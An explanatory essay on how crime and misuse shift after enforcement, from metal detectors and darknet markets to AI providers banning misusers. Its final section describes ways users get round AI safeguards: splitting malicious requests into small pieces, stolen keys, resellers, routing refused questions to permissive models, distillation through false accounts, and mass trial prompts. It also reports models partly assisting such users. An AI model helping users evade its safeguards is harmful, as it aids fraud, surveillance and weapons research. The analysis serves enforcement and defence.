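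Officials who looked only at small shipments would have thought the reform had worked. Yang could see the change because the national statistics office kept records of every shipment that passed through customs, including those to the zones. Goods smuggled past customs do not appear in these records, so displacement may have been larger than he estimated.

### Metal detectors and other attacks

Terrorism researchers had described a similar problem years earlier. US airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and there were far fewer hijackings over the next three years, according to a 1978 study by William Landes. Landes studied only hijackings, so his result could not show whether terrorists had turned to other attacks. In *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (1990), Sandler, Enders and Cauley found that metal detectors had reduced hijackings but increased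 other kinds of hostage-taking.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined quarterly counts of several types of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression, which estimates how the number of each type of attack depends on earlier numbers of every type, and tested whether the counts changed when a new policy began. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell, but assassinations, kidnappings and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building with hostages inside, rose.

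Enders also described the change as one-for-one in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. For each hijacking that the detectors prevented, terrorists carried out another attack that took similar planning, such as a kidnapping. On this estimate, the detectors did not reduce the total number of attacks. They may still have reduced harm, because a hijacking can endanger a hundred passengers and a kidnapping may have only one victim.

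The number of attacks can also fall while the harm rises. Enders and Sandler found that stronger embassy security reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations. Hostages often survive a siege, while a successful assassination always kills someone. The US National Science Foundation reports Sandler's conclusion that when terrorists attacked people instead of buildings, there may have been fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people. An evaluator who counts every type of attack can detect a change in method, but needs a measure such as deaths and injuries to judge whether people are safer.

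These studies provide weaker evidence of cause than the customs study because they look for changes over time without a comparable group that the policy did not affect. Wars, new terrorist groups or changes in foreign policy could have affected the same counts. Public Safety Canada summarises a systematic review that found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. According to the review, metal detectors reduce hijackings but may displace terrorists to other kinds of attack. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) judged metal detectors more successful than the other three policies they tested, which were embassy security, tougher American laws and the 1986 air strike on Libya.

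### Satellite alerts in the Amazon

In 2004 Brazil began to use DETER, a satellite system that compares images of the same part of the Amazon taken on different dates and issues an alert when forest has disappeared. Ibama, the federal environmental police, uses the alerts to decide where to send officers. The officers have to arrive quickly to seize or destroy tractors, because people who clear forest usually take them away when they finish.

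Forest clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell by nearly 85% in less than a decade. That fall doesn't measure DETER's effect, because the government introduced other conservation policies over the same period and crop prices also influence how much forest people clear. Comparing places with more and less enforcement can also mislead, because Ibama sends more officers where people are clearing more forest, which can make enforcement look useless or even harmful.

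Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023), in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, avoided this problem by using cloud cover. DETER cannot detect clearing through clouds, so in a cloudy year it issues fewer alerts and Ibama has less information about where to send officers, even if people are clearing as much forest as before. The researchers compared cloudier and clearer years within each of 521 municipalities between 2006 and 2016, allowing for rainfall, temperature and crop prices. They had no record of officers' movements, so they measured enforcement by the number of fines for deforestation.

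When cloud cover rose by ten percentage points, fines fell by 5.6%. Where clouds had reduced enforcement, people cleared more forest the following year. Assunção and colleagues estimate that increasing enforcement by half reduces clearing by about 25%, though by a rough calculation the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to about 50%. The link between clouds and fines also only just passes the usual test of strength for this method.

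Using DETER alerts to measure clearing would have been misleading. In a cloudy year, alerts fall because clouds block the satellite's view, but clearing later rises because officers make fewer visits. Assunção and colleagues instead measured clearing with PRODES, a separate yearly survey that uses different satellites and selects the clearest images from the dry season. They also accounted for areas that clouds had hidden from PRODES.

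PRODES can also detect some clearings that are too small for DETER. Each pixel in a DETER image covers a square 250 metres wide, about six hectares, while PRODES images have a resolution of 20 to 30 metres. If landholders had switched to smaller plots to avoid alerts, PRODES could have recorded some of that clearing, which would have reduced the estimated benefit. The estimated 25% reduction is therefore what remains after counting any such clearing that PRODES detected. It does not show how many landholders switched, because it is based on the total area cleared in each municipality, not the size of each plot. PRODES could also miss the smallest clearings.

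PRODES counts only the complete or nearly complete loss of tropical forest, so it leaves out selective logging that thins the forest without removing it. It also never reclassifies an area it has marked as deforested, so if trees grow back and someone cuts them down again, it does not count the second clearing. An increase in either practice would make the gain look larger than it was.

Assunção and colleagues also simulated forest clearing between 2007 and 2016 under weaker enforcement. They estimate that people would have cleared 338,000 square kilometres if Ibama had stopped enforcing the law, and 279,000 if enforcement had stayed as it was before DETER. PRODES recorded 69,500. The simulated totals are much less certain than the direction of the effect, because they come from applying an estimate based on modest changes in enforcement to a case with no enforcement at all.

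Clearing could also have moved to municipalities where clouds had reduced enforcement, which would have made enforcement look more effective than it was, as with interference in the policing trials. In an earlier version of the study, *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon*, Assunção, Gandour and Rocha report that displacement into neighbouring areas did not drive their results. More distant moves are harder to rule out because the study covers only municipalities at least partly in the Amazon forest region, and PRODES does not count the loss of other vegetation. If ranchers responded by clearing Brazil's savanna, or forest in another country, these figures would not include the harm.

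## Markets and online platforms after a crackdown

Imprisoning a drug dealer creates an opening for another seller, which is usually not true of imprisoning a burglar. The dealer's customers still want drugs, and with fewer sellers they may have to pay more. Higher prices reward the remaining dealers and attract new ones, so the trade can recover even if every arrested dealer gives up for good.

### Supply, demand and a seizure

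Suppose ten dealers in a town each sell 100 doses a week at £10 a dose. Police arrest two of them, which removes 200 of the 1,000 weekly doses. Buyers compete for the rest and the price rises. For each £1 increase in the price, buyers want 50 fewer doses a week, while the remaining dealers and any newcomers offer more. The table shows the result for three responses by sellers.

| Extra doses offered per £1 rise | New price | Doses sold | Share of lost supply replaced |
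|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £14.00 | 800 | 0% |
| 50 | £12.00 | 900 | 50% |
| 350 | £10.50 | 975 | 87.5% |

If nobody can supply more, the arrests shrink the trade by a fifth. But each of the eight remaining dealers now takes £1,400 a week instead of £1,000, which gives newcomers a reason to start selling. As they do, the market moves towards the last row, where the arrests have mostly changed who sells the drugs.

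The result also depends on how buyers respond to price. If they wanted 200 fewer doses for each extra £1, the sellers in the middle row would replace only a fifth of the lost supply, because many customers would stop buying before the price had risen far.

Enforcement can still shrink the trade permanently if it makes selling more expensive for everyone. Suppose the risk of arrest becomes so high that nobody will sell a dose for less than £12. Sales then settle at 900 doses, however many people are willing to sell at that price. In practice this effect may be small. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2015) cites research by Kuziemko and Levitt, which found that a 15-fold increase in US imprisonment for drug offences between 1980 and 2000 raised cocaine prices by only 5–15%. If a 10% rise in price reduces purchases by about 5%, as in the example, this increase cut consumption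 by no more than 2.5–7.5%.

### Drug routes in Mexico

Dell's own study concerns the campaign against drug traffickers by Mexico's National Action Party (PAN), which then held the presidency. Governments tend to crack down where violence is already high, so Dell compared municipalities where PAN moayoral candidates narrowly won between 2007 and 2010 with those where they narrowly lost. The two groups had similar characteristics and trends in violence before the elections. PAN mayors were more likely to take part in the federal campaign.

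After PAN mayors took office, their municipalities had 27 to 33 more drug-related homicides a year per 100,000 residents than municipalities where the party had narrowly lost. Traffickers killing each other accounted for more than 85% of drug-related violence. Dell argues that homicides rose because crackdowns weakened the group in control of an area, and rivals then fought to take it over.

To find out where the drugs went, Dell built a model of the road network. In its simplest version, a trafficker in each drug-producing area takes the shortest route to a US border crossing or a major port. When a PAN mayor takes office after a close election, the model treats that municipality as impassable and recalculates the routes. If a trafficker's shortest route is 600 km long and passes through one town, and the next shortest is 650 km long and passes through another, the model reroutes him through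 the second town after a PAN victory in the first.

The model used no data on drug seizures, so Dell could use seizures to test it. In municipalities that gained a predicted route, the monthly chance that police seized domestically produced drugs rose from 5.4% to 7%. The value of the drugs they seized rose by about 18%, although this figure is harder to interpret because most months had no seizures. The monthly chance of a drug-related homicide rose from 4.8% to 6.2%.

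Cocaine seizures on the new routes did not change significantly, which suggests that police there were not simply searching harder. If they had been, they should also have seized more cocaine, which generally enters Mexico elsewhere and travels by different roads. Dell also reran the model 1,000 times with PAN victories in randomly chosen places. The effect on the value of seizures in the real data was more than three standard deviations above the average effect in these runs.

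Dell found no significant rise in drug seizures or violence in municipalities bordering those where the PAN had narrowly won. The traffic had moved to the next-best road, which often did not run through a neighboring municipality, so a study that checked only a conventional buffer of adjacent areas would have missed the displacement.

The study does not show what share of the drugs took a new route, because nobody knows how much each road carried before. The evidence on homicides is also less robust than that on seizures. When Dell left out municipalities next to a close PAN victory, the rise in homicides was no longer significant in the simple model, but it was still significant in a model where traffickers also avoided crowded crossings. She estimates that violence increased about 30 times as much in the places that elected PAN mayors as along new routes, but treats this ratio as uncertain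 because the model will have missed some routes. Most of the harm she measured therefore came from fighting over the areas where the government had cracked down.

### When police close a darknet market

Darknet markets are websites that people reach through software that hides their location. Sellers list drugs and other illegal goods, and buyers pay in cryptocurrency, usually Bitcoin, and rate the sellers. If a site disappears, buyers and sellers can trade on another one the same day, whereas a trafficker who changes route faces a longer drive and perhaps a hostile gang.

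*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) uses Bitcoin records to examine 24 market closures between 2011 and 2019. Police raids caused nine closures. In 12, the administrators ran off with their users' money (an exit scam), and in three they closed the site voluntarily. Total trade across all markets recovered in nine days on average, and within three days in half of the cases. Five days after a closure, the number of regular users trading on another market was 85% of the number who would normally have kept trading.

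In the first week after a closure, an average of 66% of the users who moved went to a single market, usually the one with the most trade. This makes sense for each user, because sellers want to be where the buyers are and buyers want a wide choice of sellers, and it keeps the trade together. Users who moved had traded a median of about $3,900 in total, ten times as much as those who did not, so closures drove out mainly occasional users, who contributed little to total trade.

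These recovery times slightly understate the effect of the closures. Darknet trade was growing for most of the period, so it would return to its old level before it reached the level it would have had without the closure. Even so, a few more days or weeks of recovery would not mean that the closures had suppressed trade lastingly.

### The market that police ran

In July 2017 police tried to exploit this migration. The FBI shut down AlphaBay, then the largest darknet market, and said nothing about it. Many AlphaBay users moved to a smaller market called Hansa, which Dutch police had secretly taken over in June. The police ran Hansa for 27 days. They switched off the encryption of private messages, which let them read buyers' street addresses, then closed the site and announced what they had done. The drawback was that drug sales on Hansa continued while the police ran it.

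van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, studied 220 sellers who joined Dream Market, the main surviving rival, that July and August. They searched for each seller's username and encryption key on other markets. A seller can use such a key to sign messages, which proves to old customers that he is the same person. According to their chart, 50% of the new arrivals had come from AlphaBay, 8% had used both AlphaBay and Hansa, and only 2% had come from Hansa alone. (The text of the paper gives 40% for AlphaBay, but the underlying counts fit the chart.) The remaining 40% had no traceable history.

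van Wegberg and Verburgh think that many of these untraceable sellers were old ones who had abandoned their identities, because they feared that police knew who they were. The timing supports this. The number of sellers without a history grew after the Hansa announcement, just as arrivals from Hansa stopped. But Hansa had been much smaller than AlphaBay, so one would expect fewer sellers from it in any case, and some of the newcomers may have been real beginners. The researchers did not report how many sellers without a history joined in an ordinary month.

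*Measuring the Deterioration of Trust on the Dark Web* (Chua, 2021) examined the two stages of the operation separately, measuring trust on Dream Market by how much sellers gained from a good reputation. The closure of AlphaBay had no significant effect on trust, but the secret takeover of Hansa reduced it significantly.

*Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (Fonseca dos Reis, Teytelboym and colleagues, 2023) found that the number of sellers active on several markets at once, who had previously had the highest median income among sellers, fell by 97% after the operation and was still low when the data ended in early 2021. The number of buyers, however, soon returned to its earlier level, and more of them began to use several markets, perhaps to protect themselves against the next closure.

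The 97% probably overstates how many of these sellers left. Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues identified people by grouping Bitcoin addresses that seemed to belong to the same user. A seller who became more careful and kept separate funds for two markets could look like two sellers, each on one market. Part of the fall may therefore be concealment, like that seen in tax returns and customs declarations. Total trade grew over the decade they studied, despite short-term falls. The operation seems to have changed how sellers worked for years afterwards, while buyers kept buying.

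### Darknet markets since 2024

Sellers have made it easier to move between markets, as more recent closures show. Archetyp, a large drug market, had encouraged sellers to post signed messages that linked their new accounts to their profiles on earlier markets. When Archetyp went offline in June 2025, its sellers were back on forums within hours with proof of who they were, according to Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*. Many moved first to two rivals, Abacus and TorZon.

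Abacus had already grown by taking in users from closed markets. *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam*, by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, puts Abacus's share of trade on Western markets that accept Bitcoin at 17% in 2023 and over 70% in 2024. In between, one competitor closed voluntarily and police seized another. Abacus then disappeared too, apparently with its users' money. Administrators who run off with deposits may damage trust as much as police do, so it is hard to attribute every loss of confidence in these markets to enforcement.

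Some of the drug trade has left darknet markets altogether. TRM Labs' *Illicit drug sales grew and expanded outside of darknet marketplaces in 2024* reports that the number of new darknet markets fell by 42% in 2024, while online drug sales paid for in cryptocurrency grew by over 19% to nearly $2.4 billion. Sellers in the West were moving to encrypted chat and social media.

Darknet markets also persisted. CybersecAsia's *US$2.6bn of crypto funds were poured into the Dark Web in 2025* (2026) reports that they received nearly $2.6 billion in 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* gives a rise of 20% over the year before. These totals come from commercial firms that keep identifying more illegal accounts, so some of the growth may be due to better detection. They also cannot show how much people would have traded if police had not closed any markets.

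### Attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks, from a few dollars a month, to people with little technical skill. Their customers include teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam or disconnect an opponent from a game.

In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter websites. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, found that attack traffic fell only temporarily and that one booter was soon back at a new web address. Police in several countries later ran a larger operation. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those operating. In a second wave in May 2023, police seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of which had returned after the first wave.

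Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked with the police on the operation, evaluated both waves in *Assessing the Aftermath*. After the first wave, 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of these within 19 hours. After the second, all 11 came back, after a median of 42 hours. The sites that returned after the first wave had 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones.

The researchers counted attacks in four ways. Two sets of decoy servers recorded attempts to use them in attacks. The security company Netscout supplied alerts from its customers' networks. The fourth source was the totals that most booters publish to attract business. The table shows what happened after the first wave. Its Netscout figures cover only UDP attacks, a type that booters commonly sell. The last column is converted from the researchers' regression results, which adjust for season and trend.

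| Source | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | −39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | −43% |
| Netscout alerts | 100,000 | 70,000 | −16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | −13% |

All four effects are statistically significant, and Vu and colleagues put the fall in attacks at 20–40%. The fall lasted six weeks at most. These figures may overstate the effect of the first wave, because attacks often fall around Christmas. Attacks also fell significantly in two of the four datasets in December 2021, when police had closed nothing. The second wave had no significant effect in any of the datasets.

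Visits to the returning sites stayed low while attacks recovered, so customers must have found other suppliers. The two largest booters, which had reported more than half of all attacks, survived both waves. They did not grow much after the first wave, and the recovery came from new, smaller booters. Many customers already knew where else to look. Police had redirected the seized addresses to a warning page, and a quarter of the visitors to that page tried more than one seized site.

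The second wave may have achieved less because the first had removed the operators who were easiest to discourage. Those who remained were also better prepared. The median time between registering a new address and getting the site running fell from eight hours after the first wave to two hours after the second, although the samples are small.

Britain's National Crime Agency borrowed an idea from the Hansa operation and set up fake booters, which warned anyone who registered that the attacks were illegal. They attracted about 7,000 visits in two months, but activity on them mostly stopped after about a week. Posts on a hacking forum warned others about the trap. Forum users seemed more worried about arrest than five years earlier, and fewer claimed that booters were legal, but the number of attacks still recovered. The study does not measure the campaign's full effect, because police have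 continued it since, seizing another 27 booters in December 2024.

### When a platform bans a community

Online platforms face a similar problem when they ban a group of users, except that the group produces the harm itself and needs no supplier. When the discussion site Reddit bans one of its thousands of communities, the members can post elsewhere on Reddit, follow the community to another site, or stop posting.

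*Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) cites evidence that bans reduce hate speech on the platform that imposes them. That evidence covers the people who stayed and leaves out anything those who left write on a new site.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) followed two communities that left Reddit. Members of r/The_Donald, a community for supporters of Donald Trump, had discussed moving since 2017. After Reddit put the community behind a warning in 2019, the moderators built a backup site and advertised it at the top of the page. Most members therefore knew where to go when Reddit restricted posting, some months before it banned the community in June 2020. The other community, r/Incels, was for men who say they cannot find a sexual partner. Reddit banned it in late 2017, two weeks after a similar warning. A leading member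 then created a new site, and others organised the move in chat groups.

After moving, both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers, but posts by r/The_Donald's users showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation.

Whether such an outcome is an improvement depends on the size of each effect. Suppose a community has 1,000 members, of whom 900 write one abusive post a month and 100 write ten, for a total of 1,900. After a ban, the 100 worst members and 100 of the others move to a new site, while the rest stay on the old platform and stop posting abuse. The total falls 42%, to 1,100 abusive posts a month, all on the new site. The average per member there is 5.5, compared with 1.9 in the original community, although nobody who moved has become more abusive. If the 100 worst members also double their output because nobody moderates them, the total reaches 2,100 and the ban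 has increased abuse.

A higher average on the new site is therefore weak evidence of radicalisation unless researchers follow the same people before and after the move. The number of posts is also an incomplete measure of harm. Abuse on a small separate site reaches fewer passers-by, and a fall in newcomers should limit the community's growth. But the public came to know of incels largely through their association with mass murderers. If the main danger is violence by a few committed members, a site with half as many posts could be just as dangerous.

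The effects of a ban also depend on the site that receives the users. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics* compares arrivals at Voat, a Reddit-like site with looser rules, after two Reddit bans. Voat was very small when Reddit banned a community devoted to mocking fat people in 2015. When Reddit banned communities that followed the QAnon conspiracy theory in 2018, Voat had grown and already had several QAnon communities. Newcomers who arrive one at a time tend to adopt a site's norms, but a large group arriving together may change those norms. A ban can therefore affect people who were never members of the banned community, and a study that follows only the migrants would miss this effect.

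### Why some effects lasted

The most durable effect in these cases was on darknet sellers after the Hansa operation. Police had secretly run the site, which gave users a reason to distrust every other site too, as an ordinary closure would not. Police also ran fake booters, with much less success, probably because booter customers had less to fear than Hansa sellers, who risked prison. Police usually prefer to warn booter customers, whom they believe to be mostly minors.

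Fear of exposure also made it expensive for sellers to start again. Suppose an established seller earns $1,000 a month and an unknown one earns $400 a month for the first six months. A seller who has to abandon his old identity when he moves to another market loses $3,600, and he may quit if he has a better use for his time. He would lose almost nothing if he could prove he was the same seller. Archetyp's sellers did this with signed messages, which prevent the loss unless the seller believes that police can connect his old identity to his real name.

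Booter operators who came back after police closed them down lost most of their visitors, which must have hurt their business, but new booters could open cheaply and serve the same customers. Making it hard for closed operators to return may therefore not be enough. A trade will stay smaller for long only if it is also hard for newcomers to enter.

Closing all the substitutes at once should work better in theory, but none of these operations closed nearly all of them. Dream Market stayed open when AlphaBay and Hansa closed, and about half of all booters survived the first wave. The closest attempt cut off a service that many suppliers shared. In 2017 PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, and the booters' revenue fell sharply before they switched to cryptocurrency.

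Police can also try to deter buyers, which is one of several alternatives to closing markets that Jardine (2021) recommends considering. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues report that attacks on British targets stopped growing during those six months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and because it reduced demand, it left no unserved customers for rival booters. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

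## Misuse of AI services after accounts are banned

A company that bans a customer for misusing its AI model has the same problem as police who close a booter, because other suppliers offer similar services. Since 2024, AI companies have published dozens of cases in which they banned people for fraud, hacking, propaganda and other misuse. Some of those people came back within days, some took their requests to another model and some had to use a weaker one, but nobody knows how many gave up.

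### How a provider monitors its users

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run in data centres rather than on users' own machines, so their providers can check each request. Classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise prohibited uses, scan requests and can block them. The model may also refuse to answer. Investigators examine suspicious accounts, try to identify who is behind them and ban every account they can link to the same person or organisation. They then adjust the classifiers to catch the same behaviour if it returns, and may share identifying details with other companies and the authorities.

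Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The company investigated further because the applicants planned to do the work at a military institute. The block stopped that application, but it took the investigation to reveal that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, its AI model.

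Other investigations begin with a tip. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its own service, and the tip led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya.

Many harmful projects consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives the examples of translating a text, modifying code and creating a website. The company's investigators therefore look for patterns across a user's activity instead of judging single requests.

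Users can exploit the same difficulty to get round a refusal. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into smaller pieces. In another case, Claude refused to write a report for a user linked to a Chinese police academy, but answered a later prompt with advice that named ten private citizens to "control". A provider that counted refusals would have recorded a success in both cases, although both users got at least part of what they wanted. Both stayed on the service and changed their method, as the importers in the Philippines did.

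### Where a banned user can go

A user who loses an account has five main substitutes, including access keys and open-weight models. An access key is a code that lets software use an AI service, which bills the key's owner. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so they can run it on their own computers.

| Substitute | Who could still detect the misuse | What makes detection harder |
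|---|---|---|
| A new account | The same provider | The user has a new identity |
| A stolen access key | The provider that issued the key | The requests appear to come from the key's owner |
| A reseller | The provider whose model the reseller uses | Many customers share the same accounts |
| Another provider | The new provider | It may not know about the ban |
| An open-weight model on the user's own computers | No AI company | No company handles the requests |

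Only the open-weight model lets a user make requests that no AI company can see. Other organisations may still notice the results. For example, a social media company can remove fake accounts whichever model wrote their posts.

### Returning under another name

Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the biology platform and worked with partners to shut down the networks that carried its traffic. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, he was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists who used it were still reaching Claude through partner services.

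Some users spread their work over many accounts before any are banned. One man in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in turn to produce fake news for livestreams. Losing one account would hardly have slowed him, so a ban could stop him only if it covered nearly all of them. Anthropic expects him to try again and has built detection based on how he worked.

Even when every banned user returns, bans can reduce misuse if the provider finds the new accounts quickly. Suppose a fraudster needs one day to set up a new account. He loses one day in 31, or about 3% of his working time, if the provider takes 30 days to find each account, and half if it takes one day. Providers rarely publish how long returning users went unnoticed, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

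Returning users may also change what they do. In October 2024, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation, "Stop News", that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain and made unusually heavy use of AI-generated images. The operators later came back with new accounts, but rarely asked for images and mostly generated text, including scripts for short videos. They also had ChatGPT write instructions that appeared to be for other companies' video models, though OpenAI could not confirm which ones they used. VIGINUM, a French government agency, noticed that the operation's use of AI images fell sharply after OpenAI and Meta published their findings.

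Stop News did not gain a large audience with the new approach. Its main African account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and its most-watched video had 63,300 views. OpenAI had also overestimated the original operation's reach, because it believed the operation had partnerships with British websites that were probably fictional. So although the operation's change of method is well documented, there is no reliable measure of whether the ban reduced its influence.

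### Stolen keys and resellers

A user with a stolen key does not need an account. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. He targeted 42 organisations and got into the internal systems of at least 14. In a separate case, criminals took a company's key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

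Stolen API keys make it hard for a provider to recognise someone it has already banned, because the requests look like those of the key's owner. Cancelling the key protects the owner, but the banned user can carry on with another stolen key. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a thriving black market in stolen keys, so a banned user can buy one instead of stealing it.

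Resellers buy or steal access and sell it on. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The operator's logins came through the same intermediary computers as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned, so the reseller may have been returning after a ban.

Banning a reseller can cut off all its customers at once, much as PayPal did when it closed accounts linked to booters. It can also push those customers to another reseller. The provider may never have known who they were, so its records may not connect a customer who reappears elsewhere to the earlier ban.

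### Moving to another provider

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported on more than 40 networks. By the end of that period, it was finding more people who appeared to use several AI models. OpenAI banned an influence operation called "A2Z" in 2024. The following year, Anthropic exposed another operation, which OpenAI linked to the same people.

The A2Z case is good evidence that a ban by one company did not end the group's use of AI. It is weaker evidence of displacement, because the operators might already have been using Claude when OpenAI banned them, and so might only have lost one of two tools. To tell, investigators would need to know when the group started using Claude and whether its use rose after the ban.

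Many operations use different models for different jobs. Anthropic found a Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps on which most of the profiles were fake. Claude wrote messages for over 4,700 fake profiles, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for paid workers, and a third model produced profile pictures. A ban by only one provider would have forced the company to replace only one part of its system.

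The biology platform moved individual requests instead of users. Its developer had already built a way to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. After the ban, he extended this so that biology questions went to more permissive models from the start. Before releasing the change, he ran a test that failed if a prohibited question reached Claude. The better this worked, the fewer dangerous requests Anthropic would have seen, even if the scientists were asking as many as before. Claude had written much of the code, which the developer presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

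Refusing a request without banning the user can also fail to stop a project. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

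The user's other reports mentioned locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. But they also described hundreds of staff who could have written the plan themselves, so the case does not prove that an open-weight model replaced ChatGPT. The campaign had little visible effect. Its videos on one YouTube channel had no more than four views each, and the most popular image that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108. The refusal probably contributed little to this, since the user reported that social media companies had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

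OpenAI only discovered that the campaign had gone ahead because the user was still on its service. If it had banned him immediately after the refusal, it would have lost its best source of information about what he did next. A ban takes away a tool, but it also stops the provider from observing the user, so companies that ban quickly may detect less displacement than companies that wait.

### Criminal models that run on monitored services

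Some users who seem to have left the monitored services are still on them. Sellers on criminal forums advertised Xanthorox as a private, self-hosted AI that could write malware and phishing messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox ran on several commercial AI products, including Google's Gemini. Google then disabled the accounts and projects it had identified.

Xanthorox's requests still went through Gemini, so Google could act against it. Counting it as an independent model would have overstated how much misuse had escaped monitoring. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on established ones. That finding concerns late 2025, and criminals who can download a suitable model do not have to develop one.

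Customers of ordinary AI companies can be just as mistaken about which model they are using. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, believed Kimi was analysing surveillance records of a person he was following. DeepSeek also forwarded some requests, including requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police department.

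Someone who left Claude for Kimi could therefore have ended up using Claude again without knowing it. That gave Anthropic another chance to detect misuse, although the requests came through Moonshot's accounts rather than the user's own. If Anthropic blocked those accounts, Moonshot could answer with Kimi instead, and the user would then have moved to a different model.

Buyers can also wrongly believe they are using Claude. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it called cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic login details and sold those to other resellers.

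### What followed bans on copying

Some of Anthropic's most detailed evidence about what happens after enforcement concerns distillation, the training of one AI model on another's answers so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Developers often do this with their own models. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission, through large networks of false accounts.

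Alibaba's campaign was the largest. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, peaking at nearly three million a day. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, traffic quickly shifted to the second. Anthropic does not report how much traffic the second pool carried before and after the ban, so it may have replaced anything from a small part of the lost traffic to all of it.

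Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, first tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, the most capable Claude model on general sale. Fable's safeguards interfered, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees switched to an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, and to another American company's leading model. Anthropic says they chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

Zhipu's move is unusually clear evidence of displacement, because Anthropic knows what the employees tried first, why they stopped and where they went. It also shows that a provider's older models can substitute for its newest one. Anthropic could have seen a sharp fall in attacks on Fable while the same people were attacking Opus 4.6.

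Offenders can learn from refusals as well as bans. One AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different method to make it reveal its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Fish vendors in Chile learned from inspections in a similar way, but an automated user can run thousands of trials with little effort. A safeguard that blocks 99.9% of 12,000 attempts still lets 12 through, and the attacker needs only one that works repeatedly.

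Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and is the only source for most of these details. Its totals cover only campaigns it detected, over periods of two weeks to about three months, so they are a poor guide to which company copied most or whether copying increased overall.

### When a weaker model is the only one left

If a banned user switches to a weaker model and does less harm with it, the ban has partly suppressed the harm. The size of the reduction depends on how much weaker the model is and on what the user wants to do.

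Suppose a fraudster cheats 40 people a month without AI, 60 with the best open-weight model and 100 with the best closed model, which he can use only through its provider. Suppose also that open-weight models are a year behind closed ones, and that each year of progress lets him cheat another 40 people a month.

| | No AI | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 60 | 100 |
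| In a year | 40 | 100 | 140 |

A ban that pushes him to the open-weight model prevents 40 frauds a month. It would have prevented 60 if he had given up AI altogether, so displacement offsets a third of the possible gain. A year later the ban still prevents 40 frauds a month, because he is cheating 100 people a month instead of 140. It may look like a failure, since he cheated 100 a month before the ban too.

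The ban prevents less fraud if open-weight models catch up. If they were only three months behind, he could cheat 90 people a month with one, and the ban would prevent ten frauds a month. Whatever the size of the gap, this kind of suppression only slows the growth of harm.

The average gap between open-weight and closed models can also mislead about what banned users lose by switching, because users need different abilities. OpenAI reports that most of the fraudsters it banned used ChatGPT for fairly simple tasks such as translation. A model that is far behind on difficult problems may still translate a message well, so these users would lose little. Someone who needs help with advanced research could lose much more.

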